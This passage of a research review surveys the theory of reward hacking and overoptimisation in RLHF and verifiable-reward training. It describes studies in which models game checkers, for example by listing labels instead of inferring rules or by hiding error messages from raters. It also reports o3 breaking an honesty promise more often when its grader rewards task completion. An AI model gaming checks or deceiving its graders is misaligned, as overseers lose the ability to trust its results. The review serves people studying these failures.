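In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) similarly take the idea of an incomplete proxy from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory. They argue that any single score is incomplete because quality has many dimensions. Their method scores answers on three dimensions, rescales the scores so that no dimension dominates, and adds them up. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way won 56.5% of comparisons on a standard test that adjusts for length, compared with 41.9% for the same kind of training with an ordinary reward model.

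The result is useful, but the borrowed theory doesn't support the argument. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the true utility is a single number, and a proxy is incomplete when it omits something people value, so a single score that depends on every dimension is complete. Umer and colleagues rely instead on their own proposition that their method rejects any policy that improves one dimension at the expense of the others. The proposition assumes that the weighted losses exceed the weighted gain, which is the same as assuming the policy's total score is lower.

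### The 2022 definition in other words

Two rewards are hackable under the 2022 definition if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, but writers on language models often cite it for something else. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) states the definition loosely in its introduction and correctly in its analysis.

| Paper | What it attributes to the 2022 paper | What is missing |
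|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* | Hacking means that optimising a proxy strictly lowers true performance | The definition compares policies and involves no optimisation |
| Aouad and colleagues | Non-trivial unhackable rewards must rank policies identically | The theorem requires a set of policies that contains an open set |
| Moya and colleagues, introduction | The sign of hacking is that reward rises while performance declines | Policies that training never reaches also count |
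| Singha | The agent finds behaviour that scores highly but departs from the true objective | There is no second policy to compare it with |

The survey's version leaves out the most from the formal definition. The rewards in the earlier three-action example are hackable, yet fully optimising the proxy leads to the best action. A reader who combined the survey's wording with the 2022 theorem would wrongly conclude that optimising almost any imperfect proxy makes things worse.

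The survey comes closer to the original idea when it defines misspecification as a proxy's failure to preserve the order of the true reward. But it applies this definition only to single outputs, not to policies that mix them.

The condition that Aouad and colleagues omit matters less. It excludes finite sets of policies, and a language model's probabilities can be adjusted continuously, so the condition is reasonable for the systems they study.

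Singha also formally defines hacking as occurring when the proxy greatly exceeds the true reward for some state and action. This definition and the 2022 one each include cases that the other excludes. Adding 100 to every proxy reward makes the proxy far too high everywhere without changing how it ranks policies in a continuing task. In the three-action example, the proxy never exceeds the true reward, but the pair is hackable under the 2022 definition.

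The loose versions are partly excusable, because the abstract of the 2022 paper itself first defines reward hacking informally, as optimisation of an imperfect proxy that leads to poor true performance, and only then gives the stricter condition. Other work cites the paper for claims that need no definition. For example, *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) cites it among several references for the claim that reinforcement learning is prone to reward hacking.

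### When a program checks the answer

Much recent training uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests. Here "reward hacking" often means passing the check without doing the task. Moya and colleagues cite a task in which models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. Trained models often listed each example's label instead of giving a rule, and passed because the checker tested only the labels.

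In this usage a single answer can be a hack, whereas the 2022 definition applies to a pair of rewards. Moya and colleagues connect the two. They take acceptance by the checker as the proxy and correctness as the true reward, and assume that the checker never rejects a correct answer. If p is the probability that the checker accepts an answer and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the probability of a correct answer is p(1 − q). Over time it changes at the rate

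(1 − q) · (rate of change of p) − p · (rate of change of q)

Training that follows the exact gradient never lowers p. Training therefore produces a misordered pair of policies, the later one with higher reward and lower correctness, exactly when this rate is negative at some time. The proposition uses the 2022 definition directly, because it states when training itself produces the pair of policies described in that definition.

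They also work out when q grows. Consider the simplest case, a single prompt with one correct answer, one wrong answer that the checker accepts, and one that it rejects. If training can adjust the three independently, their condition reduces to q > 1/2, so whichever accepted answer is more common takes over. Suppose the model starts with a 4% chance of the correct answer and a 6% chance of the accepted error:

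| Answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 4.0% |
| 54% | 70% | 16.1% |
| 77% | 76% | 18.5% |
| 98% | 90% | 9.8% |

Correctness rises and then falls, as the gold score did in the earlier experiments, and eventually approaches zero. If the correct answer had started as the more common of the two, it would have prevailed. In a real model the answers share parameters, so an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones can also favour accepted errors over correct answers. This effect, which Moya and colleagues call leakage, can make errors spread even when they start out rare.

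The fall depends on both the reward and how the model learns. The ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so q would not change for any prompt and correctness could only rise. Much of the theory of RLHF is about this ideal policy, which would show no harm in this setting.

Another result is that the training record isn't enough to identify which accepted answers are wrong. Two different sets of correctness labels that agree with the checker produce the same prompts, answers, rewards and updates. A monitor that uses only this record therefore can't tell them apart, and a correction based only on it can't be guaranteed to reduce errors without also reducing correct answers. Armstrong and Mindermann made the same kind of argument for unknown planners, as did Everitt and colleagues, whom Moya and colleagues cite on the need for assumptions,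 for corrupted rewards. The argument has the same limit here, since the alternatives include absurd labellings and a reviewer who can read code has knowledge that the record lacks. Moya and colleagues propose checking some accepted answers independently, which reversed a decline in correctness in a test on a language model.

The formal notions are harder to apply when nobody can score the true aim. Liu and colleagues trained models in 72 simulated settings governed by social rules, such as regulations with real loopholes that legislators or agencies had later closed. With no true reward to measure, they calculated the share of historical loopholes that the models rediscovered in training, which was 61%. They defined a loophole as a strategy that exploits what the rules leave unspecified while still obeying them. This definition serves the same purpose as the comparison of two returns in the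 2022 framework.

### Does the model follow its grader?

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't distinguish a reward-seeking model from one that does what its developers want, because the two behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

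The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the model's beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of synthetic documents in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. They changed both beliefs because a model taught only what the grader prefers might infer that users want the same thing. The difference between the copies' behaviour, measured in log-odds, shows which authority the model follows. They checked the method on models trained to please a known authority, and it identified the right authority each time on short coding tasks.

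They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and completing its task:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
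| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

On 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, while preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. In a separate open model, training to exploit tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results may not hold for every model. In the forum post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, but did not find it.

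Finding out which of two objectives a policy follows is closer to the identifiability problem. The 2022 definition doesn't help here, because it classifies pairs of rewards by how they rank policies. Amin and Singh reduced the ambiguity by observing the agent in other environments, and Højmark and colleagues in effect do this by changing what the model believes about its environment. Their measurement relies on their own behavioural definition, and they have no theorem about what the data can identify. Such a theorem would have to account for the possibility that the documents change more than the intended belief, which the researchers say they cannot rule out.

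### Which behaviour does training favour?

Skalse and colleagues chose to assume nothing about the path that training takes. Some of the newest work is about that path. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. Let s be the amount of some trait in an answer, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. The average amount of the trait then changes by

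new average − old average = Cov(ω, s)

A trait can therefore spread without earning any reward, if it happens to accompany answers that do. Suppose a model gives these answers, and a training step multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.5 and of each wrong answer by 2/3:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, confident tone | 30% | 45% |
| Correct, cautious tone | 10% | 15% |
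| Wrong, confident tone | 20% | 13% |
| Wrong, cautious tone | 40% | 27% |

The share of confident answers rises from 50% to 58%, although the reward ignores tone.

The same equation applies if the trait is the true reward. As the KL penalty weakens, the ideal policy's true value rises while the proxy and the true reward are positively correlated among the answers the policy currently gives, and falls once the correlation turns negative. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy requires a positive correlation under the reference policy, which ensures that the first small step away from that policy raises true value. Finding the peak would mean measuring the correlation repeatedly as the policy changes, which requires fresh judgements of true quality.

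Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more detailed accounting called trait selection decomposition, which is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common so that developers can change them. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. The forum post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion in a toy model. In that model, a habit of reasoning about reward may be very rare at first, but it helps in every environment, while a habit suited to one task helps only on that task, so enough variety in training can make up for almost any initial rarity.

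## How do learning theorists guarantee against overoptimisation?

Learning theorists mostly treat overoptimisation as an estimation problem, caused by training data that cover some behaviour poorly. Offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, has the same problem. By 2021 theorists in that field had a remedy called pessimism, which lowers the estimated value of any behaviour according to how uncertain the estimate is.

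### One decisive comparison

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao brought pessimism to RLHF in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023). They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features of an answer and raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. That model depends only on differences between rewards, so comparisons can't determine a constant added to every reward. They remove this constant by requiring the weights to sum to zero. If every answer has its own weight, this turns rewards of 5, 3 and 1 into 2, 0 and −2, which changes no decision. If answers share features, the condition can exclude the true reward. The paper's main example avoids this with a dummy feature that no answer has.

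That example has four possible answers, and it is easier to follow with labels. Suppose an answer can flatter the user, which is worth −1, and can cite a source, which is worth 0.1. Of 10,000 comparisons, 9,999 are between flattering answers with and without a source. Only one compares a flattering answer with a plain one, and the rater gets it wrong with probability 27%. If that happens, maximum likelihood gives flattery the largest positive weight allowed:

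| Answer | True reward | Estimated reward | Margin of error | Pessimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery and source | −0.9 | 1.46 | 3.00 | −1.54 |
| Flattery only | −1 | 1.36 | 3.00 | −1.64 |
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Source only | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Maximising the estimated reward leads to flattery with a source, a loss of 1 compared with the best answer. More comparisons of the common kind would not help. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average loss in this example stays above 0.1 however large the dataset is. The pessimistic estimate picks the best answer, although no rater ever saw it, because the common comparisons measure the value of a source precisely. (The theorem leaves the size of the margin open up to a constant, which the table sets to 3.)

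Their general bound for the pessimistic policy, when the data cover every relevant feature at least a little, is

loss ≤ c · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) ) · ‖Σ^(−1/2) (φ* − v)‖

Here d is the number of features, n the number of comparisons, and δ the probability that the bound fails. φ* is the average feature vector of the best policy, and Σ measures how much the compared answers differed in each feature. The last factor is therefore large when the comparisons give little information about the best policy. The number γ shrinks exponentially as the range of rewards grows.

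Only the best policy needs good coverage. This is because, with high probability, a policy's pessimistic value is no higher than its true value, and the chosen policy has the highest pessimistic value. Its true value can therefore fall short of the best policy's by at most the gap between the best policy's true and pessimistic values.

The undetermined constant comes up again here, and the reference vector v removes its effect. If all answers share a feature, comparing them can't reveal its weight, so a naive pessimistic method would assign infinite uncertainty to every answer. Subtracting v, the features of a typical answer, removes this irrelevant uncertainty.

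Coverage is closely related to identifiability. The single comparison between flattery and a plain answer makes the value of flattery identifiable in principle, though the estimate is very poor. Without that comparison, even unlimited data of the common kind would leave the value undetermined. Zhu and colleagues also apply their method to maximum-entropy IRL, but the bound there grows with the number of possible trajectories, which can be very large.

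### Why a KL penalty is too weak

Zhu and colleagues suggested that their analysis justified penalties like the one in InstructGPT. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimisation.

In their example, a reference policy gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. Two other answers are very rare, with a probability of 1/(2n) each when there are n comparisons. One of them is worth 1 and the other 0, and the reward model has to learn which is which. The remaining answers are worth 0. With probability of about 14%, neither rare answer appears in the data, so the reward model may get them the wrong way round. For n = 1,000, the ideal policies in that case are:

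| β | KL penalty: share of overrated answers | KL penalty: true value | KL plus chi-squared: share of overrated answers | KL plus chi-squared: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 100% | 0.00 | 0.8% | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.02 | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.43 | 0.3% | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 1% | 0.46 | 0.2% | 0.40 |

Under the KL penalty, a small β lets the policy shift heavily towards the overrated answer, while a large β limits how far it can shift towards the decent one. The best β, about 0.15, gives 0.47, so a perfectly tuned KL penalty does only slightly worse here. In a version with two prompts, Huang and colleagues prove that the loss under a KL penalty can shrink no faster than 1/log n for any β, compared with 1/√n for their method. Increasing n from a thousand comparisons to a million halves 1/log n but divides 1/√n by about 32.

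### The chi-squared guarantee

A simplified version of their proof needs two quantities. Let ε be the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on the reference policy's answers, once the constant for each prompt is removed. Let C be a policy's coverage coefficient, the average of π/πref over the policy's own answers, which equals 1 + χ². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the reward model misjudges the policy's average reward by at most ε√C. If training maximises the estimated reward minus βC, then compared with any target policy,

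loss ≤ ε√C_target + βC_target + (ε√C_trained − βC_trained)

The part in brackets is at most ε²/(4β), however far the trained policy has moved, because the penalty grows faster than the possible error. Setting β = ε/(2√C_target) gives a loss of at most 2ε√C_target. With ε = 0.01 and a target whose coverage coefficient is 4, the loss is at most 0.04. KL divergence doesn't give this limit, because it can stay small while √C is large.

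This kind of guarantee, which requires coverage of only the target policy, is called single-policy concentrability. If β is set without reference to the target, the guarantee applies to every target at once, but the bound grows with C instead of √C. Huang and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to choose the best β from data. Their full bound also contains a factor of exp(2R), where R is the range of rewards. For R = 5, this factor is about 22,000. It comes from the Bradley-Terry model, under which comparisons reveal little about the size of large reward gaps.

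χPO modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known direct alignment algorithm, by adding a chi-squared penalty to its KL penalty. DPO treats β · log(π/πref) as an answer's implicit reward, where π and πref are the answer's probabilities under the trained and reference models. χPO uses β · (π/πref + log(π/πref)) instead, which is a one-line change to the code. At β = 0.1, a very rare answer that the reward overrates by one point becomes about 22,000 times as likely under the KL penalty alone, and about nine times as likely under the combined penalty.

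In the experiment, a language model with a billion parameters learned to summarise forum posts, and GPT-4o judged its summaries against a baseline:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

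χPO is much more forgiving of a bad setting. At the standard setting for DPO, in the top row, the difference is within the noise. Comparing the methods at equal β also favours χPO, because its penalty is stronger for the same β. And χPO still lost ground after four passes at β = 0.05, so the guarantee does not mean that longer training is harmless.

### Sampling more answers

Best-of-n raises the same problem without any training. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with the χPO paper, takes the reward model as given and assumes only that its error on the base model's answers is ε. It proves that for any selection method, and any C from 16 up to the largest value the base model allows, there is a case in which the method loses at least ε√C/4 against a target with coverage coefficient at most C. The bound of 2ε√C is therefore the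 best possible, up to a constant.

Best-of-n can reach this standard if someone picks the right n and the base model covers the target evenly, with no answer far more likely under the target than under the base model. Beyond some n, it gets worse. Suppose a model gives a good answer (worth 1) 10% of the time, a worthless answer that the reward model scores above the good one 0.01% of the time, and otherwise a worthless answer with a correct score of 0:

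| Answers sampled | Average true value of the answer chosen |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 0.00 |

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, randomly accepts or rejects sampled answers, rather than taking the top-scoring one, so that the result follows the policy a chi-squared penalty would produce. If the overrated answer scores 2, a penalty with β = 0.003 gives an average true value of about 0.98, and further sampling does not reduce it. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while that of the new method levelled off. The earlier result that best-of-n performance must rise and then fall led to a similar remedy, hedging, but the bound here also limits how good any remedy can be.

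### Pessimism in 2026

Recent work makes pessimism easier to apply. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives several existing corrections from one formula. If the designers' uncertainty about an answer's reward r is a probability distribution, they should train on

−β · log E[ exp(−r/β) ]

For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², this is μ − σ²/(2β), so the KL penalty already determines how pessimistic to be. In the earlier example of three reward models that disagree about an empty answer, the good answer scores 1.00 and the empty one 0.67 when β = 1. As β shrinks, the formula approaches the minimum score, and as β grows, it approaches the average, which is higher for the empty answer.

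*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-n by subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar answers, measured by how much two networks disagree. Its theorem assumes that answers are normally distributed and that the reward model is exactly right about the features that matter but also responds to irrelevant ones. Suppose the true reward is x and the reward model computes x + 2z, where z is irrelevant and both are independent and standard normal. The best of 1,000 answers by this score has an average true reward of 1.45, while selecting by true reward would give 3.24. Under the theorem's assumptions, the penalty raises the average true reward by an amount that grows at least as fast as √(log n). The guarantee does not cover reward models that misjudge the relevant features.

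The χPO guarantee assumes access to the policy that generated the data. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) removes this requirement by using an ensemble of policies. The proof holds if the ensemble never overestimates how much better an answer is than the average answer in the data. The resulting bound, like χPO's, depends only on coverage of the target.

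Some bounds on training itself also depend on coverage. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that the loss shrinks as 1/√n when the data cover the relevant features, and extends the analysis to policies that gradient ascent finds. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) bounds how far a policy trained for a given number of steps can fall short of another policy. The bound depends partly on how well the base model covers that other policy.

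### Two routes to the same penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues reached a chi-squared penalty from the alignment side, and they also used the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The two results differ mainly in where the error comes from:

| | *Correlated Proxies* | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| Source of error | The proxy may be wrong in itself | The comparisons are limited in number |
| What designers must assume | A known correlation with the true reward under the reference policy | The true reward fits the model class, and raters follow Bradley-Terry |
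| Effect of unlimited data | The error can remain | The error vanishes, and so can the penalty |
| Standard of comparison | The reference policy | Any policy that the data cover |
| What the penalty compares | Occupancies of states and actions | Probabilities of whole answers |

The inequality behind the χPO guarantee holds whatever the source of the error, but the claim that ε shrinks towards zero depends on the learning theorists' assumptions. Suppose sampling contributes an error of 0.001, but the reward model has a permanent error of 0.1 because no reward in its class is right. For a target with coverage coefficient 4, basing β on the sampling error alone limits the loss only to about 10, which guarantees nothing if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Basing β on the permanent error limits the loss to 0.4. Designers who expect a permanent error should therefore not weaken the penalty as they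 collect more data, though they need some estimate of that error.

The best-of-n theory falls between the two. Huang and colleagues do not require the reward model to come from a correct class, so their result, like Laidlaw and colleagues', allows for a proxy that is permanently wrong.

The learning theorists do not appear to have taken any of this from alignment theory. The February 2025 revision of the χPO paper cites none of the formal work by Laidlaw, Skalse, Karwowski or Armstrong, although *Correlated Proxies* was already public. It traces its chi-squared penalty to work on contextual bandits and offline reinforcement learning. It cites studies co-written by Gleave and Russell, by Dragan and by Krueger, but as empirical research on overoptimisation. The 2023 paper by Zhu and colleagues cites Ng and Russell on IRL and Gao and colleagues on overoptimisation, but not Skalse, Armstrong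 or Everitt. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 agenda for alignment research.

### When the raters or the model class are wrong

Pessimism protects only against mistakes about answers that the data cover badly. If raters in the flattery example had compared flattering and plain answers thousands of times and usually preferred flattery, the margin of error would be tiny and the pessimistic policy would still flatter. More comparisons would only narrow the margin of error around the wrong reward. The same goes for the AI agent that hides error messages from its raters.

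The guarantees also depend on the assumed model class. When Zhu and colleagues allow rewards that are not linear in the features, their bound on the estimation error has a term that does not vanish with more data. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* warns that its linear rewards may miss risks from more complex human preferences.

The last part of the χPO paper relaxes the Bradley-Terry assumption and allows preferences that don't come from scores, so a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The aim becomes to find a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues prove that coverage of such a policy is no longer enough to find one, even with unlimited data.

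Suppose, for example, that the data contain only comparisons between answers A and B, which come out even. In one possible world, an unseen answer C always beats B but loses to A 60% of the time, so always giving A meets the aim. In another, A and B swap roles, so always giving B meets it. The data cover A and B well but fit both worlds equally. Every policy, including any mixture of the three answers, loses to some answer at least 56% of the time in one of the two worlds.

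They recover a guarantee under a stronger coverage condition, using a version of χPO in which the policy competes against itself. The difficulty is an identifiability problem of the kind Skalse and colleagues study, since two hypotheses produce the same data but require different policies. However, the proof adapts a construction from offline learning in two-player games, and the paper does not use their invariance or misspecification theorems. Those theorems would need further work to be useful here, because they assume a reward exists and the misspecification results concern demonstrations.

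Zhu and colleagues ended their 2023 paper by calling for a general account of behavioural models for RLHF, including alternatives to Bradley-Terry. The invariance theorems, published at the same conference that year, already described what could be learned about a reward from unlimited data under several such models. Learning theorists would still have to work out how many comparisons each model needs.

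## Why did some results spread and others not?

Nearly all of these results appeared at leading venues, so publication alone does not explain which ones spread. The reason must lie in the results themselves or in the people who might have used them.

### Where the results appeared

| Result | Venue |
|---|---|
| Every reward fits every policy | NeurIPS 2018 |
| Definition of reward hacking | NeurIPS 2022 |
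| Misspecification of the standard behavioural models | AAAI 2023 |
| Invariance classes | ICML 2023 |
| STARC distance; sensitivity to misspecification; geometry of Goodhart effects | ICLR 2024 |
| Raters who see only part of what happened; catastrophic Goodhart | NeurIPS 2024 |
| Identifiability for agents who do not discount exponentially | AAAI 2025 |
| Correlated proxies | ICLR 2025 |
| Low training error without low regret | ICML 2025 |
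| Long article on identifiability and misspecification | *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026 |

The long article reached the journal more than a year after Skalse and Abate posted it in November 2024. Their misspecification paper began as a workshop paper at NeurIPS 2022, according to ML Anthology's page *Skalse, Joar Max Viktor*. They then published it at AAAI 2023, which accepted 1,721 of 8,777 submissions, according to the University of Oxford's *Outstanding Paper Award at AAAI23 Conference on Artificial Intelligence*. AIhub's *Congratulations to the #AAAI2023 best paper winners* (2023) lists it as the year's only outstanding paper, apart from one student paper. The award is for work that "exemplifies the highest standards in technical contribution and exposition", which is not a measure of later use.

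Learning theorists also have two specialist conferences, COLT and ALT (Algorithmic Learning Theory). Judging by titles, neither has recently published a paper on reward identifiability or the definition of reward hacking. No title on either topic appears among the 169 papers in ML Anthology's *COLT 2024* (2024), or in PMLR's *The Thirty Eighth Annual Conference on Learning Theory* (2025) and *The Thirty Ninth Annual Conference on Learning Theory* (2026). The same is true of ALT in PMLR's *International Conference on Algorithmic Learning Theory* (2024) and *Algorithmic Learning Theory* (2026). A paper with an unrelated title could still contain a relevant theorem.

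This absence is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks, because work on IRL seems to go to the general conferences whoever writes it, even though Russell first posed the problem at COLT. Metelli, for example, had two papers at COLT 2024 on other problems in sequential decision-making, one of them with Restelli. But Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli published their theorem on the feasible reward set at ICML, although it contains the kind of sample-complexity bound that COLT specialises in.

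Alignment researchers can also publish at COLT. Vanessa Kosoy, who tried to define goal-directedness in terms of complexity, published *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* there with Alexander Appel in 2025, and *Ambiguous Online Learning* in 2026. COLT's 2026 *Call for Papers* encourages submissions from newcomers, though this doesn't show how reviewers treat them.

### What newcomers read

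Surveys and textbooks cover these results unevenly. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* teaches identifiability for entropy-maximising agents, but credits it to the economists and to Cao and colleagues. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* gives a looser version of the 2022 definition. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* warns that a reward model with a low average error can still produce a bad policy, and the ICML 2025 paper in the table makes the same point.

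Bista's deep reinforcement learning textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), covers RLHF and common failure modes, and lists "reward design and reward failure" among its recurring subjects. Bista advises readers to concentrate on six ideas before memorising algorithms. The six include bootstrapping, exploration, and a combined entry for constraints, safety and evaluation, but not identifiability or Goodhart's law. This is only weak evidence about what a student would learn, since a book can cover a theorem without listing it among its main ideas.

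In this small sample, the warning that proxies fail reaches readers more easily than the theorems about when they fail. That is understandable in a book for engineers, because a reader building a controller for a drone network can act on advice to check the reward but would need much more help to apply a theorem about invariance classes.

### Skalse's case for a theory of reward learning

Skalse had hoped to give reward learning a mature theoretical foundation, and in 2025, near the end of his doctorate, he set out a research programme to do so. The programme would establish which methods are reliable, which assumptions they require, and how they fail. He wanted quantitative guarantees based on assumptions that others could inspect, and doubted that experiments alone could provide enough assurance for very powerful systems.

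He argued that rewards were worth studying because other ways of giving an AI system a goal depend on what people already know how to do. A chess program that imitates strong players might become slightly better than any of them, but to invent new strategies it needs something like a reward to maximise. When people asked him whether language models had made reinforcement learning outdated, he answered that his theorems concern the problem of pursuing a goal over many steps, whatever the algorithm, and that reward optimisation would matter again once developers wanted better-than-human performance. The growth of training with verifiable rewards supports that prediction, but in such training a program supplies the reward, so nobody has to infer it from behaviour.

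He concentrated on IRL partly because recorded behaviour is far more plentiful than human comparisons and because the problem was hard enough to force progress on deeper questions. He wrote that researchers should probably give up on IRL if small errors in the behavioural model turned out to cause large errors in the inferred reward.

Skalse claimed that, with a bit more attention, the field could have a "mathematical theory of outer alignment" within one to three years. Outer alignment means specifying the right objective, as opposed to getting the trained system to pursue it. One reader objected that the programme did not really tackle outer alignment and only helped with pragmatic attempts at it, by clarifying which reward functions people could realistically specify. Skalse replied that he did expect it to come close to a solution. He expected the theory either to establish how reward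 learning can solve the problem, with a proof that the method works, or to explain why it can't.

That reply makes the claim easier to satisfy than it first sounds, because a proof of impossibility would also count as success. Such a proof would be valuable, but developers would still have no objective to give their systems. Skalse conceded that the programme does little for inner alignment, which may be the bigger problem.

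Much was still missing. His list of open problems includes environments with several agents or hidden information, people whose preferences change, and safe ways to optimise a reward that is known to be imperfect. Even the basic question of when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order in every environment was open. They do if they differ only by potential shaping and positive scaling, but some other pairs do too. Suppose the only reward comes from pressing a button in one state, and each press lights either a red lamp or a green one. One reward function gives 1 for red and 0.1 for green, and another gives 0.1 for red and 1 for green. Whatever the odds of each colour, both rank policies by how much they press the button, with earlier presses counting for more. Yet no combination of shaping and scaling turns one function into the other.

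Two other items on the list would have mattered more to learning theorists. Skalse had studied misspecification mainly for demonstrations and much less for RLHF. In the simple case of comparisons between possible trajectories in a deterministic environment, he expected the ranking of policies to stay correct if the assumed noise level was wrong, but not if there was any other error. He also noted that much of his analysis assumed infinite data, and suggested that others work out how many samples each method needs.

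### Testing the explanations

Learning theorists had an obvious reason to ignore these results, which lacked sample bounds. The feasible reward set fits this explanation, because Metelli and colleagues turned an old ambiguity into an estimation problem with a bound that others could try to improve. COLT also publishes work on identifiability. PMLR lists two such papers from 2025, one about treatment effects and the other about latent structure models, and both titles refer to estimation as well as identifiability.

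Karwowski and colleagues supplied an algorithm with a guarantee, a rule for stopping before true reward falls, but hardly anyone seems to have used it. Cao and colleagues' main theorem assumes a perfectly known policy, yet statisticians built on it. The difference is how easily others can reuse the result. A researcher can put an estimated policy straight into Cao and colleagues' formula, whereas the stopping rule requires a bound on an angle that nobody has measured for a real reward model. Gao and colleagues' curves are also easy to reuse, since anyone with a gold model can fit them.

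Some results may also have failed to spread because learning theorists already had terms and tools for the same problems. This fits RLHF theory, where Huang and colleagues derived their chi-squared penalty with tools from offline reinforcement learning and without any definition of reward hacking. But it doesn't fit the feasible reward set, which caught on even though Ng and Russell had already described the set of compatible rewards in 2000. It also doesn't explain the reception of the 2022 definition of reward hacking, since learning theorists do not appear to have had a rival definition.

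That definition may have been too strict to be useful. Laidlaw and colleagues thought so and wrote their own. But strictness can't fully explain why some results spread and others didn't. The STARC distance gives a graded answer, yet its clearest technical use is still by the group that proposed it. And Moya and colleagues used the strict definition successfully by applying it only to policies that training produces.

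The timing was also unlucky, because the main papers came out between 2022 and 2024, as attention was moving to language models, and most of their examples were small MDPs. Learning theorists turned to language models too. COLT's 2026 *Conference Program* includes workshops on AI agents and on reasoning models, and PMLR lists a paper from the same conference on best-of-n by Ved Sriraman and Adam Block, who had also worked on the earlier best-of-n theory. This explanation works less well for the invariance theorems, which cover comparisons between trajectories and so apply to RLHF. Theorists also kept working on IRL, and published new statistical results on it in 2025 and 2026, mostly without using the invariance theorems.

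Finally, so few people did this work that there was nobody to turn its theorems into tools for others. ML Anthology lists eleven publications by Skalse, and Abate, his supervisor, co-wrote eight of them. The Future of Humanity Institute, which had supported Armstrong's and Skalse's work, closed in 2024. Skalse planned to leave the area for at least two years after 2025 to work on another approach to safety guarantees.

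Cao and colleagues' result spread even though they were only three mathematicians. The group in Milan was also small, but it kept working on the same problem from 2021 onwards. That continued work also makes the feasible reward set look more widely adopted than it is, because two of the three later papers that used its formulation of the problem came from Milan, and only the one by Kim and colleagues came from elsewhere.

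Reusability explains more of these cases than anything else, although it is partly judged in hindsight. The shortage of researchers probably made the problem worse, because those who proved the theorems were best placed to add the missing sample bounds and extend the results to RLHF.

### Was the reception unusual?

The uneven spread may need little explanation. Most theory papers attract a few background citations and no direct successors, and several of the papers discussed here are only two or three years old. The two communities also overlapped from the start. Russell, who had posed the IRL problem, later co-wrote the invariance paper, and alignment researchers submitted to the same general conferences as other machine-learning researchers.

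This reading is right about the overlap in people, but that overlap did not always spread the theorems. Huang and colleagues, for example, cited experiments by several of the alignment researchers but none of their formal papers on reward hacking.

Nobody seems to have compared how often later papers use the invariance theorems in a proof with how often they use other theory results. The comparison would need theory papers from the same conferences and years that have no connection to alignment. Without that baseline, a low count for the invariance theorems could reflect indifference to alignment research, or it could be typical of theory papers.

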